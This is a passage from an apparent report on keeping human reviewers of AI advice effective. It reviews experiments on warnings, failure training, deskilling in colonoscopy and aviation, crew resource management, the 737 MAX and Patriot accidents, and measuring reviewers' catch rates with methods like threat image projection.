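If warnings worked, they would be a quick alternative to a long course. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested them in three experiments with a made-up medical task from their earlier paper, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants judged whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells, which indicated whether the patient had an invented disease. After a practice test, they classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was wrong on ten of these, always for the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 samples without advice.

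Each of the 175 students in the first experiment learned either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The last experiment also had a group that saw no AI advice. The table shows how often people misclassified the mix of colours that the AI got wrong. For the second experiment, it averages two versions of the task.

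| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | Told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second | Warned | 17% | 14% |
| Second | Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Third | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| Third | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments are encouraging. Students who heard that 20% of the advice was wrong made fewer than half as many of these errors as students who heard nothing, although the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Hearing that 80% was correct seemed to help less, but the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance.

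The third experiment repeated the second, but this time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People without the AI misclassified 4% of these samples, while people with it misclassified about eight times as many, whether or not they had read a warning.

The AI's influence also continued after it was removed. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of these samples, compared with 6% for people who had never used it, a significant difference. The warned group misclassified 15%, which was not significantly more than the group that had never used the AI, and Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the continued influence. This experiment gives that conclusion only limited support, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The second experiment supports it better, since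 the warned group made fewer errors both with the AI and after its removal.

Some of the carry-over persisted despite the warnings. Vicente and Matute also showed people samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI classified these samples in the direction of its bias more often than people who hadn't. In the first two experiments, a warning did not significantly reduce this tendency.

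Students in the first experiment who heard nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. Yet they followed its wrong advice more often than students who had read a figure for its accuracy. Knowing roughly how often an AI is wrong does little to protect people who do not check each recommendation. In this task, a glance at the picture was usually enough to spot an error, so a warning only had to make people look. Warnings will probably achieve less where errors are harder to see.

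### Practising with an AI that fails

Operators who have seen the AI fail may check it more carefully than those who have only heard that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

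In the test that followed, the aid missed a fault again. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% did not notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% and 18% did not notice in time. The students who had only heard about failures had presumably learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training, but in a real spacecraft that first fault could have caused serious damage.

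When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the training made no difference. In an earlier experiment by the group, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not watch the system more closely when no alarm had sounded. Practice with omission errors therefore doesn't seem to protect against commission errors, or vice versa. A vet who has seen the AI stethoscope miss a murmur may still believe it when it reports one that isn't there.

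Seeing an aid fail once can make people much less likely to follow its wrong advice later. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students use a similar aid. For half of them, it gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The aid gave five or twenty correct diagnoses in between, and the longer run did not significantly increase the risk of following the wrong one. But the test took place in one session, so the result doesn't show whether the lesson would last for months.

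Reichenbach and colleagues found that six of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not looked at every relevant reading. The other five had opened them all, but four of these did not seem to have taken in what they saw. Those four needed to say what the readings showed and compare that with the diagnosis, so training them only to open the readings would not have helped.

Seeing failures also makes people less willing to use an AI, which isn't always an improvement. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the failures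 were on simple or complex diagrams made little difference.

For someone who cares only about the expected payment, a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance of success, and 21 cents implies 42%. The first group had seen the AI succeed 90% of the time and the last group 50%, so the first group's bids were surprisingly low. They may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions, or disliked the gamble. The experiment did not test whether participants could recognise a bad diagram, but it suggests a risk in training. If half the practice cases contain wrong advice, operators may conclude that the AI is wrong half the time, so the trainer should tell them the real error rate.

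### Teaching the patterns of failure

Operators can direct their checking better if they know where the AI tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which groups of cases are worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all the AI's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

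Suppose that 300 of the recommendations in the main example are doses for children, and that 100 of these are wrong. Those 100 are half of the AI's 200 errors, so the pattern's coverage is 50%. The other 200 doses are right, so its error ratio is 100/200, or 0.5. "Complicated patients" might have higher coverage but a much lower error ratio, because most advice about them is right, and operators can't do much with a pattern like that. A pattern with a high error ratio but tiny coverage is hardly worth remembering.

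To find patterns, Stringham and colleagues sorted test questions by existing labels, such as the school subject or the mathematical skill required. They kept the groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2% of its errors.

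An organisation whose cases have no useful labels needs another method. The simplest one in the study gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common. Another model then rated from 1 to 5 how well these descriptions matched the patterns known from the labels. The average ratings ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 across models and sets of questions. A more elaborate method, which first groups similar questions, had average ratings from 2.4 to 3.1.

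Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used the elaborate method in 2023 to teach people about AI failures. After this training, people classified images more accurately with an AI's help, but they did no better on exam questions with help from a language model. Stringham and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may have been too vague to be useful, and that accuracy may have been the wrong measure. Someone who has learned not to trust the model on anatomy, but doesn't know any anatomy, will get the question wrong whether or not they follow its answer.

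They therefore measured whether people could predict when the model would fail. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said for each of 20 questions whether they would use the AI. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved. Since the questions and descriptions came from the 2023 study, the better result is due to the new measure, not better teaching. The experiment had no group that repeated the questions without the lesson, and participants took both tests in one sitting.

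Some participants applied the patterns too widely. After learning that the model was good at sociology, they seem to have trusted it on moral dilemmas too, and their accuracy in predicting its failures there fell from 64% to 12%. They had also learned that it was bad at calculations and apparently extended this to questions about machine learning, where their accuracy fell from 50% to 8%.

Even so, teaching a narrow pattern can introduce far fewer new errors than a general warning. Suppose a lesson affects only the 300 children's doses, where it raises the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 90% and their false override rate from 1% to 5%. They then catch 30 more errors and make 8 more false overrides. The disclaimer considered earlier prevented 20 errors but added 98.

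Training should teach pharmacists to work out children's doses themselves, because only two thirds of the AI's doses for children are right. Software that can recognise a child's prescription can send it to a specialist automatically, which is safer than relying on pharmacists to remember. Training is more useful for patterns that the software can't recognise, such as a recorded weight that looks wrong for the child in front of the nurse.

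### Testing whether people still accept right advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Operators who reject more advice after a course, whether it is right or wrong, haven't gained that ability, but a test containing only wrong advice will make it look as if they have. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which people trusted a fair model less after a warning about bias. In their own study, warnings did no visible harm when the AI was right, perhaps because the task was so easy.

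To detect this kind of harm, organisers have to measure, before and after the course, how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice. The table gives invented results for 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 95% | 50% | 95 + 50 = 145 |
| After a course that only makes people suspicious | 85% | 65% | 285 + 35 = 320 |
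| After a course that helps people tell the difference | 95% | 65% | 95 + 35 = 130 |

Both courses raise the catch rate by 15 points, but the first more than doubles the number of errors. In signal detection terms, the first course changes people's criterion (how readily they call advice wrong) without improving their sensitivity (how well they tell wrong advice from right).

The two rates can be plotted on a graph, with right advice followed on the horizontal axis and wrong advice overridden on the vertical. A group that has become better at telling right advice from wrong moves up without moving left, while a group that has only become more suspicious moves up and to the left. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used such a graph to compare ways of displaying AI advice. With one display, people followed 67.8% of right advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice. With another, they followed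 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. People were more trusting with the second display, but no better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

### A sample course

A hospital training 40 pharmacists to review AI-recommended doses could pick 20 at random to take the course before the first test and train the other 20 after it. This costs nothing extra and provides the untrained group that the 2025 trial lacked.

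All 40 pharmacists first review 30 cases without the AI. Those who get many of these wrong need to learn more pharmacology first, because they can't work out the right dose just from knowing that the AI is unreliable. All the pharmacists then review 40 cases with AI advice, which is wrong in ten of them, to establish each group's catch rate and false override rate.

The practice cases come from the hospital's incident reports and red-team results. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* likewise recommends simulations with deliberately wrong advice. Some cases should contain a wrong dose and others a dangerous drug combination that the AI failed to flag, since practice with one kind of error may not help with the other. The course also needs correct doses that look suspicious, such as an unusually high dose that a specialist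 has good reason to prescribe. Without these, pharmacists may learn to reject anything that resembles a known failure.

Before each decision, the pharmacist writes down the information the dose depends on, such as the child's weight. Right after the decision, the trainer gives the right answer and shows where in the record the pharmacist could have found it. Telling pharmacists only whether they were right is probably not enough, since the participants in Choudhury's experiment were told this after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

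All 40 pharmacists take the first test, which has 40 new cases. Five contain new examples of the failures taught in the course, five contain kinds of failure that it did not cover, and 30 have right advice. If the trained group does better only on the failures it was taught, it has learned a list rather than a general habit of checking. The list may still be worth having, but the hospital has to keep it up to date. Each group makes 100 decisions on taught failures and 100 on untaught ones, so chance could explain a difference of up to about 14 percentage points between the groups on either set. The margin is wider if a few pharmacists account for most of the misses.

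The hospital repeats the test with new cases after about six months. That interval is a guess, because none of the experiments above followed people that long. If the catch rate has fallen most of the way back to its level before training, the pharmacists need shorter, more frequent practice.

Operators also need new training whenever the AI changes. Someone who had learned the five areas of school maths where GPT-3.5 was weak would have been needlessly wary in at least four of them after switching to GPT-4o.

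## Keeping operators able to work without the AI

An AI that works well leaves its operators little practice in doing the job themselves. They need that practice to take over when the AI breaks down and to review its advice while it is running. A pharmacist who no longer calculates doses, for example, has less of a basis for checking the AI's dose.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and power plants. She pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then expect the same operator to take over when the automation fails. By then the operator may be as clumsy as a beginner after months of watching a screen. Taking over is also harder than ordinary work, because the operator usually first has to find out what went wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated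 systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

She also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the experience of running their plants by hand, which the operators of her day had gained before automation arrived.

### What happened to doctors who used AI in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of skill loss in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. In examinations without it, the doctors found at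 least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The confidence interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. The doctors may have had less time for each one, rather than less skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

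The results with the AI on suggest that something besides the doctors' unaided skill also changed. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. If only their unaided skill had declined, the AI should have kept detection at or above the old level. Chance could explain the shortfall, as could patients with fewer adenomas or doctors in more of a hurry. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

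A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

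| Doctors | Unaided, before the AI | With the AI | Unaided, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not rule out a loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, because they tested doctors after the AI had gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less skilled. Even a temporary effect would matter in an outage, because the doctors would have been using the AI the day before.

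*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a single Japanese centre. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026), two British doctors, Henry and East, point out that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the AI and 16 with it, and suggest that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways nobody had measured.

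None of these studies tested doctors who had used AI for every case for years. The Japanese centre had the AI in only half its rooms, so its doctors kept practising without it, and the Norwegian doctors each did between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with it. A slow loss of skill would not show in the usual quality figures, because they include the AI's help. In US veterans' hospitals, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% after AI arrived, but *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports an accompanying editorial's warning that the AI could hide trainees' lack of skill until the AI is removed.

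### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have long worked with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with all the automation off. A second pilot sat beside them and did what they asked, but would not point out problems.

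The pilots could still fly by hand. Without the autopilot or the display that shows how to steer, they strayed from only 1 of 48 assigned courses during the arrival, though they missed more of their assigned speeds and altitudes than with the automation on.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. Most had no trouble operating the old navigation equipment. They made errors because they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

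Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. The pilots found it much easier to notice a fault than to diagnose it, and a reviewer of AI advice needs to do both.

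The experiment had no group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill the 16 had lost. But its results fit a 1971 experiment, in which people trained to fly by instruments kept their hand-eye skills after four months without practice and lost much of their memory for procedures. Among the 16, pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who closely follow what the computer is doing may stay in practice. Or the inattentive pilots may have been worse navigators to begin with.

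### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Under the standard US rules, airline captains return to the simulator at least every six months and other pilots at least once a year. In a proficiency check, an examiner has them handle emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. A pilot who fails cannot carry passengers until they retrain and pass. Many sessions also include a complete flight in real time. The instructor introduces a fault, lets the crew handle it without help, and then reviews their decisions with them.

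Pilots also practise handling failures of the automation, such as the autopilot disconnecting at a bad moment or the two airspeed indicators showing different speeds. Instructors have to vary these faults. In Casner's experiment, pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because their airlines repeated a few familiar failures.

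Simulators alone give little practice, so airlines also let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. *Flightpath Management* (2022), nonbinding guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says that every pilot should be fully capable of flying manually and that an airline's policy should identify suitable opportunities to do so. An airline might allow it in clear weather at a quiet airport, but not in fog or heavy traffic. Casner and colleagues say that pilots who switch off only the autopilot, and still follow the steering display, probably don't get enough practice in reading the instruments.

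### Crew resource management

A pilot's skill doesn't help if nobody acts on what the pilot notices. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain worked on a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer mentioned the falling fuel but did not press the point, and the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Airlines responded to this and similar accidents with crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and divide the work. Junior members learn to state a concern, propose an action and repeat the challenge more firmly if they get no answer. Captains learn to invite objections before the flight and to answer them. Airlines now test these skills along with flying, for example under the FAA's Advanced Qualification Program, an alternative to fixed training hours.

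There is good evidence that this training improves attitudes and behaviour, but only weak evidence that it reduces accidents. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published evaluations. Participants generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as intended in simulators or on flights, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had made flying safer. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 16 evaluations. They found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but they also had too little evidence to judge the effect on accidents.

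Accidents are so rare that even better research could hardly establish whether the training reduces them. Suppose one flight in 5 million ends in a fatal accident and the training halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 235 million flights with trained crews and as many without. Airlines became much safer over the decades in which they adopted the training, but they also got better engines, better weather forecasts and devices that warn pilots of mountains.

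Deaths after surgery are common enough for researchers to measure whether team training reduces them. In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had introduced team training based on crew resource management with 34 that had not yet done so. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the hospitals with training and 7% in the others. The study did not assign hospitals at random, and the programme also included briefings and checklists, so the training may not explain all of the difference.

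Crew training helps people pass on their doubts, but someone first has to doubt the AI's recommendation. In the flight simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues described earlier, two-person crews followed wrong automated instructions as often as people working alone.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what training cannot fix. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain raised the nose more than 20 times, but the software kept pushing it down, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

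Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within about four seconds, using an existing checklist for uncontrolled movement of the stabiliser, the part of the tail that the software moved. But Boeing tested this assumption without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

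Skilled pilots could save the plane. The day before the crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. But their report to the engineers didn't mention that they had used the checklist, so the next crew did not learn from their experience.

After the crash, Boeing told pilots about the fault, yet an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people. Its crew also switched off the motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They had a written description of the problem, but no rule had required them to practise handling it in a simulator. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid such a rule because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training.

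Bainbridge had argued decades earlier that if a failure leaves only seconds to respond, the response must be automatic, and that if it can't be and the possible harm is unacceptable, nobody should build the system. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and act only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training. A hospital that buys an AI should likewise ask what the vendor assumes staff will notice, and how fast, and then time its own staff with the usual alarms sounding.

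### The Patriot missile batteries

During the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile aimed at its radar and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

According to the British inquiry into the first case, the crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification signal was not reaching them, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry found that the crew had completed their training, but it had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.

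John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since its early years, studied the failures for the army. He reported that earlier tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but this information had not reached operators' training or procedures. Crews drilled routines until they could perform them quickly, but had little practice judging whether the system was right. Hawley argued that automation made the job look simpler but left its hardest part to the crew, who therefore needed more expertise.

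More drills of the same kind would have made the crews faster, when they needed to take more time before deciding whether to fire on the Tornado. They had the equivalent of the 747 pilots' hand-flying skills but not enough of the thinking skills. Knowing the system's failure patterns would have helped, as would a rule that let them hold fire when a track looked odd and was not heading for anything they had to protect. Soldiers also get little real practice. *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, points out that some military tasks may never come up in anyone's career.

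### Nuclear control rooms

Operators of US nuclear plants spend more time in training than airline pilots do. Crews typically train about one week in every five or six. They take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. They train with the people they work with, in a simulator that copies their own control room. Pilots often fly with someone they have just met, so airlines depend more on standard procedures that every pilot knows.

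The nuclear rules also deal with lack of practice. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before working alone again. Examiners can fail a whole crew as well as an individual, for instance if nobody performs a safety-critical step. A crew that fails must retrain and pass another test before going back to the control room.

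Simulator training can't prepare operators for everything. The operators at Three Mile Island had trained on a simulator that could not reproduce the accident they faced in 1979. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies. A trainer can at least choose faults that the trainees have never seen.

### Choices for a hospital or agency

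An organisation should first ask whether it needs people to carry on without the AI. An agency that can safely delay its decisions for two days may find it cheaper to stop work during an outage, but an emergency department cannot stop. In both places, reviewers still need enough skill to judge the AI's advice while it is running.

The organisation also needs enough people. If AI lets 10 caseworkers do the work of 20, half the cases will have to wait during an outage, however skilled the caseworkers are. Switching the AI off for one planned shift, with extra staff standing by, will show how large the shortfall is.

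**How many unaided cases.** Working without the AI can harm patients. In US veterans' hospitals, adenoma detection rose by 4.2 percentage points where AI was introduced and fell by 0.7 points elsewhere, so the AI may raise detection by about 5 points. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for 100 of them to keep its doctors in practice. About five patients will go home with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. If the AI is otherwise unavailable for only 10 cases a year, preventing a 6-point drop in the doctors' unaided detection rate would help fewer than one patient a year in those cases. Switching the AI off for practice would be worthwhile only if it also made doctors better at working with the AI.

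Doctors can often practise unaided without depriving patients of the AI's help. In independent-first review, they judge every case themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. If looking twice takes too long, as it may in colonoscopy, they can practise on recordings. Switching the AI off for real patients is easier to justify where the AI adds little, as with the experienced Norwegian doctors. Trainees should do enough unaided work to show that they can manage without the AI before they start to rely on it.

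**How often to test.** No study has established the right interval between tests. Six months, the interval for airline captains, is a reasonable start. But the 1971 experiment found that people forgot procedures within four months, so operators may need to practice rare and complicated tasks more often. If scores fall from one test to the next, the interval is too long.

Daily results are too noisy to replace a test of each doctor's skill without the AI. To have an 80% chance of noticing that one doctor's detection rate had fallen from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies by that doctor before the fall and another 800 after it. The hospital can track the rate for a whole department, but it should test individual doctors on stored cases with known answers.

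Suppose 40 pharmacists each calculate 30 doses without the AI, and the pass mark is 24. A pharmacist who is normally right 90% of the time will fail about 3% of the time, so even if all 40 are that good, at least one will probably fail by chance. One who is right only 75% of the time will pass about a third of the time. The hospital should therefore give anyone near the pass mark a second set of cases. It could also treat a potentially fatal mistake, such as a tenfold overdose, as a failure whatever the total score, much as nuclear examiners treat a missed critical step.

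A pharmacist who fails again should keep working, but a colleague should check their doses independently until the pharmacist has retrained and passed. As with covert tests, managers should not punish anyone for failing. If many pharmacists fail at once, the schedule or the training is probably at fault, and the hospital can no longer count on these pharmacists as a backup for the AI.

### Where aviation's conditions do not hold

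Aviation has very good simulators because engineers know how a 747 behaves. Nobody can simulate a patient or a troubled family nearly as well. Recorded X-rays work well for practising diagnosis from images, but a written file is a poorer substitute for a child-protection visit because somebody else has already decided what to ask and write down.

Pilots also have a standard procedure for most faults, so an examiner can tell whether they followed it. But two good doctors may treat the same patient differently, so before a test, several specialists should agree on which answers are acceptable and leave out the cases they can't agree on.

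Ordinary work without the AI may not maintain skill in jobs where people can repeat the same mistake for years without finding out. A pilot who drifts off altitude can see it within seconds, but a radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for two years, and a judge who keeps somebody in jail never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Where feedback is this slow or absent, organisations have to supply it themselves, for example by mixing old cases with known outcomes into the week's work and giving the answer the same day. Where no one ever learns the outcome, as with the person kept in jail, a test can only compare the judge with other judges.

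## Measuring whether the safeguards work in use

A pharmacist who passes a skills test may still approve wrong doses on a busy afternoon, so an organisation also has to measure how well its reviewers do in daily work. How often they override the AI is the easiest number to collect, because the software usually logs it, but managers can learn little from that number alone.

### What an override count leaves out

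In the main example of 10,000 recommendations, reviewers catch 120 of the 200 wrong ones and reject 98 right ones, for a total of 218 overrides. The table shows two other ways to reach almost the same total.

| Situation | Wrong advice | Caught | Right advice rejected | Overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 200 | 120 | 98 | 218 | 178 |
| The AI gets worse and the reviewers less careful | 400 | 120 | 96 | 216 | 376 |
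| Reviewers override at random | 200 | 4 | 214 | 218 | 410 |

A manager who watched only the overrides would see no difference, although the errors more than doubled. To notice the difference, the manager needs to know how many recommendations were wrong, to calculate the catch rate, and how many were right, to calculate the false override rate. The log contains neither number because it doesn't record which recommendations were wrong.

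An override log also omits errors that the AI and the reviewer both make. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI read mammograms first and a human reader second. The human readers missed 45 cancers. In 13 of these cases, the AI had marked the cancer and the reader dismissed the mark, which a log would record as an override. In the other 32, the AI had missed the cancer too, so a log would show no override.

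Some overrides have nothing to do with the AI's accuracy, for example when a patient refuses the recommended drug. The software can ask for a reason, but it should do so after the override has taken effect, since people correct fewer errors when a correction takes extra work.

### The prevalence effect

A baseline test with planted errors supplies both denominators, but if the AI is rarely wrong, the test will probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in use. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

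In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This may be partly because people who keep answering "nothing there" start to press the button too soon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) explains that letting people correct their last answer removes the effect in simple searches but not in difficult ones.

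The effect also appears among specialists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in daily work.

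Apart from the number of cancers, the session differed from daily work because the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues think this would, if anything, have made the radiologists less motivated. But people may try harder when they know somebody is scoring them, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

Detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as on how often any target appears. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice in recognising the rarest items, which may account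 for some of the gap. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases but makes twenty kinds of mistake equally often, a reviewer will see each kind once in a thousand cases on average.

In the largest review of these experiments, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that making targets rare makes people demand much more evidence before they report one (g = −1.80), but does not reliably change how well they can tell targets from everything else.

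The shift was much larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI advice seldom get such quick feedback, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on them. Small studies also reported larger shifts than big ones, which may mean that journals were more likely to publish striking results.

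None of these experiments tested people who review AI advice, and searching an image for a gun is different from judging a written recommendation. An organisation therefore can't use a standard formula to correct a laboratory catch rate. It can instead measure the catch rate in daily work, where errors are as rare as usual.

### Threat image projection

Airports can use threat image projection to check whether their safeguards work in practice. This software adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Unlike a covert test with a fake bomb, it runs all the time and needs no undercover testers.

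*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the system at one European airport. For about 2.9% of bags, the software adds an item from a library of about 1,000 prerecorded images at a random place in the bag's image. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the officer must re-examine the bag without the added image. If not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

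The threat image projection system used in X-ray baggage screening records each hit and miss, and alerts officers at once when they have missed a projected threat (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). Officers know the system monitors them. EU rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers based on their scores.

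Buser and colleagues used records of 1.2 million projected threats and 728 officers over four years to examine whether the scores are good enough for such uses. They first calculated reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. Textbooks recommend at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and 0.8 or preferably 0.9 for decisions about one person. The table gives the average number of projected threats each officer had to see, and the number of bags this implies.

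| Reliability | Projected threats per officer | Bags per officer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | about 4,300 |
| 0.8 | 214 | about 7,400 |
| 0.9 | 481 | about 16,600 |

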